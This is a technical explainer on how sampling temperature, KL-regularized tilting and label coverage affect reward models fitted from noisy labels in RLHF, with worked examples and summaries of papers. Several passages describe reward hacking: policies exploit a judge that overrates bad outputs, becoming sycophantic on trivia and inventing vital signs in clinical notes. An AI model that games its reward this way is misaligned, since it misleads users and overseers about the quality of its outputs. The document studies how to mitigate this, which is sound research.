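# How sampling temperature affects the accuracy of a reward model learned from noisy labels

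## Noisy labels, reward models and the temperature of a sampling distribution

A reward model is a function that gives each input a score. Developers fit it to judgements that people or other programs have made about examples. When the model is used to train a language model, the input is usually a prompt and a response, and the score estimates how good a person would find that response. The estimate is needed because people can't judge every response. A physician, for example, can review some drafted clinical notes, but not every note that a training run produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use, developers collect judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The language model is called the policy when it is treated as a rule for choosing responses.

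The judgements, or labels, are noisy and scarce, so it matters which inputs are labelled. Inputs can be drawn broadly from the starting language model's outputs (the reference distribution) or concentrated on those that already look good. A temperature parameter controls how strongly sampling favours the inputs that look good, and it has three effects that are easy to confuse. It changes how much the fitted function varies between batches of labels. If no available function matches the true reward everywhere, it can also change which function the fit approaches, even with unlimited labels. Finally, it changes how much harm results when a policy optimizes the remaining error.

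### Two kinds of label

The simpler kind of label is a score with added noise, y = r(x) + noise, where r(x) is the true reward of input x. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) draw the noise uniformly between two fixed limits, independently of the input. The usual fitting method is least squares, which chooses the available function r̂ that minimizes the average of (y − r̂(x))² over the labeled inputs.

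Preference data for language models mostly consist of comparisons instead. A labeler sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns rewards into choice probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The label-noise scale s sets how erratic the labeler is. With a reward difference of 1, the labeler picks the better response 73% of the time at s = 1 and 62% at s = 2. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) mentions this scale in a footnote and sets it to 1, a common choice.

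Real labelers often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that labelers in two early RLHF projects agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Two labelers who independently pick the better response 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If all pairs were equally hard, that accuracy would imply a typical reward difference of only about 1.4 times s.

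For comparisons, the corresponding method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the r̂ that makes the observed choices most probable. With s set to 1, this means minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)). This term is 0.13 for a pair that r̂ ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward. Doubling both r and s also leaves them unchanged, so the fit recovers only the ratio r/s. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that error should fall as 1/√n with n noisy comparisons, but faster, as 1/n, when the learner copies an existing reward model and so sees the reward differences directly.

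### Error is an average over some set of inputs

Both fits minimize an average over some distribution. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) write the likelihood loss as an expectation over prompts and the pairs generated by a sampling rule. Pairs that this rule never generates contribute nothing to the loss, however inaccurate r̂ is on them.

The guarantees have the same limit. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the squared error in reward differences, summed over only the sampled pairs. Zhu and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and show that the fitting error shrinks like √(d/n). But they measure that error in a norm built from the feature differences between the compared responses, so a feature on which no compared pair differs has zero weight.

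Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions where the guarantee holds, but the policy that takes the highest-scoring action still loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size above one. A very high score is most likely to be an error where there are few labels, and a policy that picks the highest score will pick that error. They correct for this with pessimism, which subtracts a larger penalty from estimates that the data cover poorly. The loss then falls as 1/√n.

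*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on its training inputs and its accuracy on the optimized policy's outputs. The policy may find lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

### The tilted distribution

Which inputs will the learned reward meet in use? For a policy trained in the standard way there is an exact answer, at least on paper. Take the reference distribution p, multiply the probability of each input by exp(r(x)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

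q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here q is the tilted distribution, Z is the rescaling constant, and β is the tilt temperature. An example with three responses is enough to show how the tilting works.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Tilted, β = 2 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 44% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 20% | 66% |

At β = 2, the mediocre response A is still the most common. At β = 0.5, response C has two thirds of the probability, although the reference produces it only one time in ten. As β falls towards zero, the probability of C approaches 1, and as β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the reference.

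The formula matters because it solves the problem that RLHF poses, which is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a two-line proof that q maximizes the objective. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of that policy from q. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero exactly when the policy is q. In the table, at β = 0.5, the tilted distribution scores 1.06 on this objective. Always answering C scores 0.85, because the larger penalty outweighs the extra reward, and staying at the reference scores 0.5.

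Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL term, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward sequence, even if the reward is perfect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts the same formula, treating β times the log-ratio of policy to reference as the reward, so it can fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many training algorithms optimize approximations to the objective, so a real policy may not match the ideal q.

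The exponential also makes small errors dangerous. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that acts as judge in place of human experts. In its simplest example, most outputs are good, with true reward 0, and the judge scores them correctly. A small fraction are bad, with true reward −1, and the judge overrates them. If 1% are bad and the judge gives them +1, its mean squared error under the reference is only 0.04. Tilting the reference by the judge's scores at β = 0.1 makes more than 99% of outputs bad and raises the mean squared error to nearly 4.

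A milder version of this occurred on trivia questions where the user first says they believe a wrong answer. The starting model chose that wrong answer on 3.1% of the questions. Tilting the model towards a judge that rewards agreement with the user, at β = 0.25, raised the rate to 37.7%.

### Three quantities called temperature

The tilt temperature β divides the reward in the exponent, so lowering it concentrates sampling on high-reward inputs. The decoding temperature T divides a language model's logits (the raw scores from which it computes each next token's probability), so lowering it concentrates sampling on likely text, regardless of its reward. The label-noise scale s divides the reward difference in the model of the labeler, so changing it affects how reliable the labeler's answers are but not which inputs are sampled.

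*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses separate parameters for the reference model and the reward, but its reference parameter reshapes the probabilities of whole responses, whereas T works token by token. That paper, like Dandapanthula and colleagues', uses β for the inverse of the tilt temperature (the 0.25 in the trivia experiment appears there as 4). Readers comparing papers therefore need to check whether β means the tilt temperature or its inverse.

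β and s also interact. Suppose the labelers' true noise scale is 2 and a developer fits the comparisons with s = 1. Even with unlimited data, the fitted rewards come out at half their true size. Tilting by them at β = 1 then gives the distribution that the true rewards would give at β = 2.

### Sampling from a distribution that depends on the answer

A developer who wants labels from the tilted distribution q, because the policy will end up there, faces a circular problem. The formula for q contains r, which the labels are meant to estimate. Higuchi and colleagues face the same problem, since the loss they would like to minimize weights each squared error by exp(r(x)/β), which nobody can compute. They therefore analyze two substitutes for r in the weight, the noisy label and the output of a frozen, imperfect reward model.

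In practice, people start from a score they already have. Dandapanthula and colleagues optimize against the existing judge and use the resulting policy to help draw inputs for labeling. Feng and colleagues describe it as standard to collect extra preference data midway through training, when a partly trained policy can generate the responses. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) apply the idea repeatedly to sequential decision tasks. They optimize the current reward estimate, ask for preferences between the resulting behavior and that of a reference policy, add a correction to the reward, and repeat. Best-of-N is a substitute that takes less compute, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) includes experiments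 on comparisons between the best of four responses and a random one.

These methods all inherit errors from the score they start from, but they correct some more readily than others. If the earlier estimate overrates a response, they sample it and the new labels expose the mistake. If it underrates a response, they rarely sample it, and the mistake can survive many rounds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that over-optimistic rewards account for most of the examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking (cases where a policy scores well but fails at the real objective). The surviving errors would tend to be missed opportunities instead, so this imbalance may be tolerable.

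### New draws, old draws and coverage

A developer who already holds labeled draws from the reference can instead keep them and weight each one by exp(r̂(x)/β) in the fit, where r̂ is an earlier estimate. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, explains that rejection sampling produces a new set of equally weighted samples, while importance sampling uses the old samples with weights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses importance sampling to imitate a tilted policy, with 8,192 reference responses per prompt.

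With the same weights, both methods estimate the same average. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it cannot supply information about responses that nobody labeled, such as response C if it never came up among the reference draws.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted inputs dominate the average. Kish's formula, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) adapts, defines this size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For n non-negative weights, it lies between 1 and n. A thousand reference draws from the table above have an effective sample size of about 867 at β = 2 and 217 at β = 0.5. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by finding the number of direct draws that would give the same variance. The derivation assumes that the squared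 deviations of the averaged quantity are unrelated to the weights, which is doubtful when the weights are a function of the reward, so the result is best taken as a guide.

Coverage describes the same mismatch at the level of distributions. It measures how well the labeled inputs represent the inputs the learned reward will be used on, usually by a density ratio, which is an input's probability in use divided by its probability in the labeled data. For response C at β = 0.5 the ratio is 6.6. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) states coverage conditions as a bound on either this ratio or the χ²-divergence, which is the average of the squared ratio over the labeled distribution, minus one. In a large sample, the effective sample size is close to n/(1 + χ²).

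How much data coverage a method needs depends on which policies it might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that DPO and similar methods, when they learn from a fixed dataset, need data that cover every possible policy. Reinforcement learning that samples during training and limits its KL divergence from the reference policy needs coverage only of the policies within that limit.

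Dandapanthula and colleagues connect coverage to what a developer finally cares about. Measure a policy by its true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. The loss from optimizing a fitted reward in place of the true one is then at most

(1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the fitted reward's error on the labeled distribution.

The coverage factor is the largest density ratio, relative to the labeled distribution, of any tilted policy on the path between the fitted reward and the true one. It depends on where the labels come from. More labels reduce the variance, but they do not reduce the coverage factor if they come from a distribution that covers those policies poorly.

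They propose drawing the outputs to be labeled from an "envelope", a distribution that gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability it would have under the tilt of any plausible reward. They count a reward as plausible if it is close to the existing judge, but concede that this assumption typically cannot be verified. With 256 labels on the trivia questions, the error after tilting stayed above 33% when the labeled answers came from the starting model and fell to 2.1% when they came from the envelope. Each label in that experiment corrected only one answer, so the choice of answers mattered more than it would for a reward model that generalizes.

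Their test on clinical notes is closer to practice, though a language model stood in for the physicians. The untrained model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of notes. Training with eight labeled notes from the starting model raised that share to 19.8%, while training with eight from the envelope lowered it slightly, to 1.0%. They find that sampling from the judge-optimized policy alone is not always enough, because a judge may overrate several kinds of bad output to different degrees.

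Other work gives different answers about which responses a developer should label next, given a fixed number of labels and a reward estimate that is still partly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) favors samples from the current policy. It proves that, for one family of problems, labeling only samples from a fixed base distribution can make regret fall logarithmically with the number of labels, over a range of label counts where on-policy sampling achieves a polynomial rate. Zhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed purely for exploration would compare the pairs whose feature differences are least covered by past data, regardless of whether either response is good.

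## A quadratic reward worked through by hand

The effect of sampling temperature can be worked out exactly when the reward has a single peak and each input is a single number. The figures in the example below are original calculations, not results from a published paper.

Each input is a number x, and the reference distribution is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). The true reward is

r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2,

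which peaks at x = 2. Only about 2% of reference draws lie above the peak. A labeler scores each input as r(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². A developer then fits a quadratic, a + bx + cx², to n of these labels by least squares, with n large. Because the true reward is itself a quadratic, the fit approaches it wherever the inputs come from. Changing the sampling temperature therefore changes only the variance of the fit.

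The reference density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and multiplying it by exp(−(x − 2)²/(2β)) gives the tilted density, up to a normalizing constant. The exponent is still quadratic in x, so the tilted distribution is also normal. The coefficient of x² is −(1 + 1/β)/2, which gives a variance of β/(1 + β), and completing the square gives a mean of 2/(1 + β). If the developer intends to use a policy with β = 1/4, its outputs will have mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, and the fitted reward needs to be accurate on those outputs.

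### The error formula

Let the sampling distribution be normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and measure inputs on its scale, z = (x − m)/s. Any quadratic is a combination of three functions: 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Under the sampling distribution, each has an average square of 1, and the product of any two averages zero. Least squares then estimates each of the three coefficients with variance σ²/n, and their errors are uncorrelated. The expected squared error at a point z is the sum of the squared functions times that variance:

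(σ²/n) × (1 + z² + (z² − 1)²/2) = (σ²/n) × (3 + z⁴)/2.

The factor multiplying σ²/n is 1.5 at the center of the sampled inputs, 9.5 at two standard deviations from it and 129.5 at four.

What matters is the average of this over the target distribution, where the reward will be used. If the target is also normal, z has some mean d and variance k there. The gap d is the distance between the two means in sampling standard deviations, and k is the ratio of target variance to sampling variance. The average of z⁴ is then 3k² + 6kd² + d⁴, so the average squared error is

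(σ²/n) × [1.5 + (3k² + 6kd² + d⁴)/2].

When the sampling and target distributions are the same, k = 1 and d = 0, and the bracket equals 3, the number of fitted coefficients.

The bracket is a special case of a widely used statistical quantity. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the target error of a maximum-likelihood fit scales as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the sampling and target distributions, which measure how precisely data from each distribution would determine the parameters. *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (2016) calls the trace the Fisher information ratio. In Ge and colleagues' example, a linear regression with normal inputs, the trace grows with the square of the gap between the two distributions'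 means. For the quadratic it grows with the fourth power, so a more flexible curve extrapolates less reliably.

The table gives the bracket for five sampling temperatures and two targets. Multiplying an entry by σ²/n gives the average squared error.

| Sampling temperature | Sampling mean | Sampling variance | Error on the β = 1/4 target | Error on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = ∞ (the reference) | 0 | 1 | 6.37 | 3 |
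| β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.86 | 21.5 |
| β = 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.45 | 77.2 |
| β = 1/4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 313 |
| β = 1/9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 9.98 | 1,648 |

### Why moderate concentration works best

As the sampling temperature falls, the error on the β = 1/4 target first falls and then rises. At high temperatures most of the error comes from the gap d. Reference inputs center on 0 and the target centers on 1.6, so the developer has to extrapolate. At low temperatures most of it comes from k. Inputs drawn at β = 1/9 lie so close together that noise can easily hide the slope and curvature of the reward between them, and the target has twice their variance. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 labels, the root-mean-square error would be larger at β = 1/9 (0.100) than for reference inputs (0.080) or at β = 1/2 (0.049).

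The bracket reaches its minimum of 2.44 at a sampling temperature of about 0.45. This is above the target temperature of 0.25 because each label affects the whole fitted curve, and widely spaced inputs determine its slope and curvature better than crowded ones, even though sampling from the target would put every label where the reward will be used. Raising the sampling temperature slightly above 0.25 spreads the inputs out while moving their mean only a little from 1.6. Past 0.45, the harm from the shifting mean outweighs the benefit of the extra spread.

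The error also rises slowly as β increases past its best value. At β = 1 the error is only 17% above its minimum, while at β = 1/9 it is about four times the minimum. At least in this example, a developer who is unsure which temperature to use is therefore safer with the higher one.

If the reward model must also score ordinary reference outputs, concentrated sampling makes it less accurate on them, as the last column of the table shows. At β = 1/9 the developer would need about 550 times as many labels to match the accuracy of reference sampling on these outputs. Mixing the two sources avoids most of this loss. If half the labels come from the reference and half from the β = 1/4 distribution, the error is 2.31 on the target and 3.69 on the reference. The mixture does better on the target than any single temperature because the reference draws determine the overall shape of the curve and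 the tilted draws determine its height near 1.6.

The best sampling temperature also depends on how error is measured. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, so a constant error does not affect the policy. If we measure only the error's variance across target inputs, the bracket becomes k + k² + 2kd². The five rows are then 1.26, 1.14, 1.22, 2.00 and 7.60, and the best sampling temperature rises to about 0.9. By this measure, even sampling from the plain reference is better than sampling from the target. For large n, the policy's expected loss on the KL-penalized objective is the bracket times σ²/(2βn), where β is the policy's own temperature. At β = 1/4, this is the bracket times 2σ²/n.

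*Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) shows that a mismatch between training and test inputs can reduce test error whatever the function being learned. A Caltech thesis by Gonzalez (2015) describes a simulation with 31 distributions on an interval and 1,000 randomly generated classification problems for each pair of distributions. With the test distribution fixed, mismatched training inputs gave lower test error than matched ones in most runs for 14% of the pairs, so matching was usually the better choice. Gonzalez calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its "dual".

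Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, find a similar benefit when training and test data mix the same components in different proportions, even if learning one component does not help with another. The 2021 paper *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* mostly fixes the training distribution instead and searches for test distributions with lower error. This is less useful to a developer, who can rarely choose where a model will be used.

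*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) objects that the advantage of a mismatch in some earlier results of this kind might come from a poor learning method and disappear with a better one. That can't explain the quadratic example, at least if the noise is normal, because no unbiased estimator then has a lower variance than least squares. The paper also proves a more extreme result for Boolean functions, that some classes an efficient learner can learn from one training distribution may not be learnable when the training distribution matches the test distribution.

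### Weighting reference labels

Suppose the developer instead reweights n labeled reference draws by their density ratios so that they resemble draws from the β = 1/4 target. A draw at x = 2 gets a weight of about 11, while a draw at x = 0 gets a weight close to zero.

The average squared weight is 6.91, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of n/6.91, or about 14% of n. The weighted fit has an error of 15.5 on the target, compared with 6.37 for an unweighted fit to the same labels. Kish's formula would predict an error of about 20.7 (3/0.145) for the weighted fit, but it doesn't account for how the weights relate to the fitted functions.

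The weights do harm because both fits estimate the same three coefficients. A label at x = −1 helps estimate a, b and c even though the policy will almost never produce that input. Giving it almost no weight discards that information and corrects no bias, because the unweighted fit is already unbiased. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, when all labels have the same noise variance, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator that is linear in the labels. If the noise variance differed between inputs, weights could help, but the right weights would be the inverse of that variance, regardless of reward.

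Ge and colleagues extend this beyond least squares. They prove that if the model class contains the true model, the unweighted maximum-likelihood fit is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor, among all methods that use the same labels. Their result for the weighted fit requires a bounded density ratio, which the unweighted result does not, and its error bound is never smaller than the one for the unweighted fit.

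The situation changes if the developer uses the wrong model class, such as a straight line fitted to the same quadratic reward with unlimited labels. The best line on reference inputs is 2x − 2.5, which has an average squared error of 1.31 on the target. Weighting the inputs to resemble the target gives the line 0.4x − 0.82, which reduces that error to 0.02. Neither line matches the reward everywhere, but the weighted line approximates it well where the policy will be.

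The difference is much larger once a policy optimizes the fitted line. Tilting the reference by the unweighted line at β = 1/4 moves its mean to 8, far past the peak, and lowers the average true reward from −2.5 to −18.5. Tilting by the weighted line moves the mean to 1.6 and raises the average true reward to −0.58. The weights change which function the fit approaches, which here helps far more than their added variance hurts. Ge and colleagues likewise show that when the model is wrong, the unweighted fit can approach the wrong answer on the target even with unlimited data, while the weighted fit approaches the best available one.

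Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to approximate almost any true function, which supports leaving the weights out in practice. This does not settle the question for reward models, because a network that can represent the true reward may still have too few labels to learn it. Ge and colleagues also note that earlier work on flexible kernel methods found unweighted fitting suboptimal. Gonzalez proposes an algorithm for deciding case by case whether to weight, since weighting helps only if the benefit of a better training distribution exceeds the loss in effective sample size. Higuchi and colleagues study whether reward weights might also help a neural network find the relevant feature.

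### Choosing the inputs directly

Temperature gives only coarse control over what to label, because one number sets both the center and the spread of the inputs. In optimal experimental design, a much older field of statistics, the statistician chooses the inputs directly, picking the set whose information matrix optimizes some summary measure. Among the common measures, D-optimality maximizes the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the joint uncertainty about all the parameters. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the parameters' variances, and G-optimality minimizes the variance of predictions, usually the largest variance over a given set of inputs.

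Suppose the developer in the quadratic example can label any inputs between 0 and 3.2. The D-optimal design puts a third of the labels at each end and a third in the middle, at 1.6. Its error on the β = 1/4 target is 2.73, which is lower than the error from sampling from the target, even though the design doesn't use the target. A design that directly minimizes the target error puts three quarters of the labels at 1.6 and an eighth at each end. Its error is 1.54, compared with 2.44 for the best single temperature. This design puts labels at x = 0, a mediocre input with a reward of −2, because distant points determine the slope and curvature with few labels.

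These designs rely on the true reward being quadratic. A quadratic can pass exactly through the average labels at any three points, so labels at only three points can never show that the true reward has some other shape. Sampling at a temperature is less efficient, but it spreads labels over many inputs, so the developer may notice if a quadratic fits poorly.

A design that minimizes target error also requires the developer to know the target. In *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015), the target is a fixed pool of unlabeled examples, and the aim is to choose the sampling distribution that minimizes the Fisher information ratio. For most models, this ratio depends on the unknown parameters. The method therefore labels a small random sample, makes a rough estimate of the parameters, computes the best distribution as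 if that estimate were correct, and draws the remaining examples to label mostly from that distribution. One extra round of this kind is enough to come close to the best achievable error. The paper does not cover the case where the model is wrong.

Linear regression needs no pilot sample in their setting, because the information matrix depends only on the inputs. The quadratic fit is a linear regression with features 1, x and x². But a developer who wants accuracy on the tilted distribution would still need a pilot sample, because the location of that distribution depends on the reward.

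### Optimal design for reward models

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) apply the approach to comparisons between language-model responses. They start with a pool of prompts, each with several responses, and choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. Like Zhu and colleagues, they use the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in d known features. Each pair is represented by a vector b, the difference between the features of its two responses. If π(b) is the share of labels that pair b receives, the information matrix is roughly V = Σ π(b) b bᵀ. They choose π to minimize the largest value of bᵀV⁻¹b over all pairs in the pool. This largest value is proportional to the variance of the estimated reward difference for the least certain pair.

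The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that the same design maximizes the determinant of V, so D- and G-optimality coincide. It also shows that the criterion's smallest achievable value is d and that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs. In the quadratic example, d is 3, and the D-optimal design keeps the bracket at or below 3 everywhere between 0 and 3.2. The bracket's average is therefore at most 3 for any target in that range, so a developer can rely on the bound before knowing where in the range the policy will end up.

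Scheid and colleagues judge a method by the reward lost when a developer picks the response with the highest estimated reward, for the prompt where that loss is greatest. With T labeled pairs, their method keeps the expected loss to about d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. They give the example of two optimal responses with similar features. Comparing them yields little information, so concentrating on good responses is not the best way to learn the reward.

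The guarantee requires at least d² labeled pairs for d features, and Scheid and colleagues put the usual number of pairs at 1,000 to 100,000. Even 100,000 pairs allow only 316 features, while the standard version of BERT, one of the text encoders they suggest, produces 768. The guarantee also requires the whole pool in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary chooses them, no method is sure to converge, because the last prompt may depend on a feature that no earlier pair varied. Scheid and colleagues also bound the features and the reward weights so that no choice is more certain than about 88%. This lets them ignore, up to a constant factor, how little information a comparison carries when its outcome is nearly certain. The paper reports no experiments.

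Neural reward models learn their own features, so the fixed features in this theory are only an approximation. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the features from the last layer of the current reward model to choose a batch of pairs, then collect the labels, retrain and repeat. The information in a pair depends on the unknown choice probability, so they substitute the current model's estimate. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and report that two classical design methods were the most effective and stable. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped the reward model learn more from the same number of labels.

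They recommend D-optimality partly because it does not require the developer to specify the target, meaning the inputs the model will have to score. But the quadratic example suggests that leaving out the target can increase the error, which was 2.73 for the design chosen without it and 1.54 for the design chosen with it. Developers of reward models often have some idea of the target, since they can generate responses from a partly trained policy.

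A design fixed in advance also makes no use of the labels as they come in. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests this on Anthropic HH, a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses, selecting 50 pairs at a time and averaging over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well at first but improved little near the end. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs whose outcomes the current model predicts with the least confidence, started slowly and caught up later. A rule combining the two criteria consistently classified held-out preferences more accurately than the other methods. But the held-out preferences are ordinary pairs from the same dataset, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on the outputs of an optimized policy.

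Another approach is to choose the comparison whose answer is expected to give the most information about the model's parameters, measured by mutual information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) builds on this criterion, which requires a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters, not just a single best estimate. Most of the design-based methods instead treat the reward as approximately linear near the current estimate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, researchers have not fully studied how accurate that approximation is for deep networks.

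## Sampling in two stages under a KL penalty

A developer who wants labels from the tilted distribution can first label a broad sample, fit a rough reward model to it, and use that model to draw a second, more concentrated sample to label. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove bounds on how many labels each stage needs. In their analysis, poor coverage by the reference policy increases the number of labels needed in the first stage only, and the KL penalty means that far fewer labels are needed to reach high accuracy.

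### The setting and its coverage conditions

The setting is a contextual bandit, in which a prompt arrives and the learner chooses a response, then sees a noisy score for that response only. Scores lie between 0 and B. The learner fits a reward model from a class of functions that contains the true reward. N is the size of this class or, if the class is infinite, the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely.

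They judge a policy by the KL-penalized objective, which the true reward's tilted distribution maximizes. A policy's loss is its shortfall from that maximum. The aim is a loss of about ε. (The paper writes η for 1/β.)

The main guarantee depends on a data-coverage coefficient, D². This is the largest possible ratio, across all pairs of reward functions in the class, of the pair's squared difference on any one response to their average squared difference over reference outputs. If D² is small, two functions that agree on typical reference outputs can't disagree badly on unusual ones.

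For a reward that is linear in d features, D² is at most the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is a response's feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ under the reference. G-optimal design minimizes the same quantity, so a well-chosen reference policy can bring D² down to order d. In the quadratic example above, the ratio at an input z is (3 + z⁴)/2, so D² is about 130 if inputs lie between −4 and 4, and infinite if they are unbounded.

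Two other conditions compare probabilities instead of rewards. Global coverage is the largest factor by which any policy can raise a response's probability above its reference probability. Local coverage, C, is the largest such factor among policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 2B/β. A reference policy can have good data coverage and poor local coverage, or the reverse.

### The algorithm

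1. Draw m prompts, sample a response to each from the reference policy, and collect scores.
2. Fit a reward model to these scores by least squares.
3. Tilt the reference policy by the fitted reward at temperature β. This gives an intermediate policy.
4. Draw n new prompts, sample a response to each from the intermediate policy, and collect scores.
5. Refit the reward model to all m + n scores, without weights.
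6. Tilt the reference policy by the new reward model and output the result.

When the labels are comparisons instead of scores, the developer samples both responses in a pair from the same policy and fits the reward model by maximum likelihood instead of least squares. The developer needs only two rounds of labeling, with one policy update between them. Zhao and colleagues consider this more practical than collecting human feedback while the model is changing.

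The first stage has to produce a roughly accurate intermediate policy. Tilting divides reward errors by β, so an error of β changes a response's weight by a factor of e. If the first and final fits are both within β of the true reward everywhere, then no policy on the path between the final policy and the ideal one gives any response more than e⁴ (about 55) times its probability under the intermediate policy. The second-stage labels therefore cover every policy that affects the loss, even if the reference policy covered them unevenly.

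### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward. A small error can reverse the ranking of two responses, and the resulting loss can be as large as the error. Since reward errors typically shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε² labels.

With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly as the estimated reward changes. Near the maximum of a smooth objective, a small deviation costs almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues show that

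loss ≤ (1/β) × average squared reward error,

where the average is over responses from a policy tilted by some reward between the fitted one and the true one. The squared error shrinks as 1/n, so a loss of ε takes only about 1/ε labels.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often. A is truly better by some margin, but the fitted reward is higher for B by the same margin. The table gives the loss for two values of this margin.

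| β | Loss, margin 0.1 | Loss, margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 |

Halving the error halves the loss without a penalty, but cuts the loss by three quarters at β = 1. At β = 0.01 the policy picks the same response almost every time, so the penalty barely helps.

The penalty also makes the ideal policy easier to learn. At β = 1, that policy picks A only about 52% of the time even when A's reward is higher by 0.1. Part of the faster rate comes from the fact that learning this policy doesn't require telling close responses apart.

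### How many labels each stage needs

Up to constant factors, Zhao and colleagues prove that the final policy has a loss of order ε, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, if

m ≈ (D²/β²) × B² log(N/δ) and n ≈ (1/(βε)) × B² log(N/δ).

The coverage coefficient appears only in m and the target accuracy only in n, apart from a weak dependence through the tolerance used to count N. m contains the factor 1/β² because the first fit must be accurate to within β everywhere.

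They also prove a lower bound. For any ε below 1/256, any β below 1/4 and any algorithm, there is a problem that requires at least a constant times the smaller of

log N/(βε) and log N/ε².

Their hard problem has many prompts with two responses each, one better than the other by a margin c. Failing to identify the better response lowers the KL-penalized objective by about c²/β when c is small compared with β, so only margins above roughly √(βε) matter for a target error of ε. Detecting a margin of c takes about 1/c² noisy labels, so each prompt needs about 1/(βε). Without the penalty, margins as small as ε would matter, and each prompt would need about 1/ε² labels. Ignoring constants, at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 each prompt needs 10,000 labels with the penalty and 1,000,000 without it.

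This lower bound matches the second-stage requirement but has no separate D²/β² term, so it leaves open whether the first stage needs that many labels. It also shows that the fast rate is unavailable once β is smaller than ε, because the 1/ε² term is then the smaller of the two and the penalty no longer reduces the number of labels needed.

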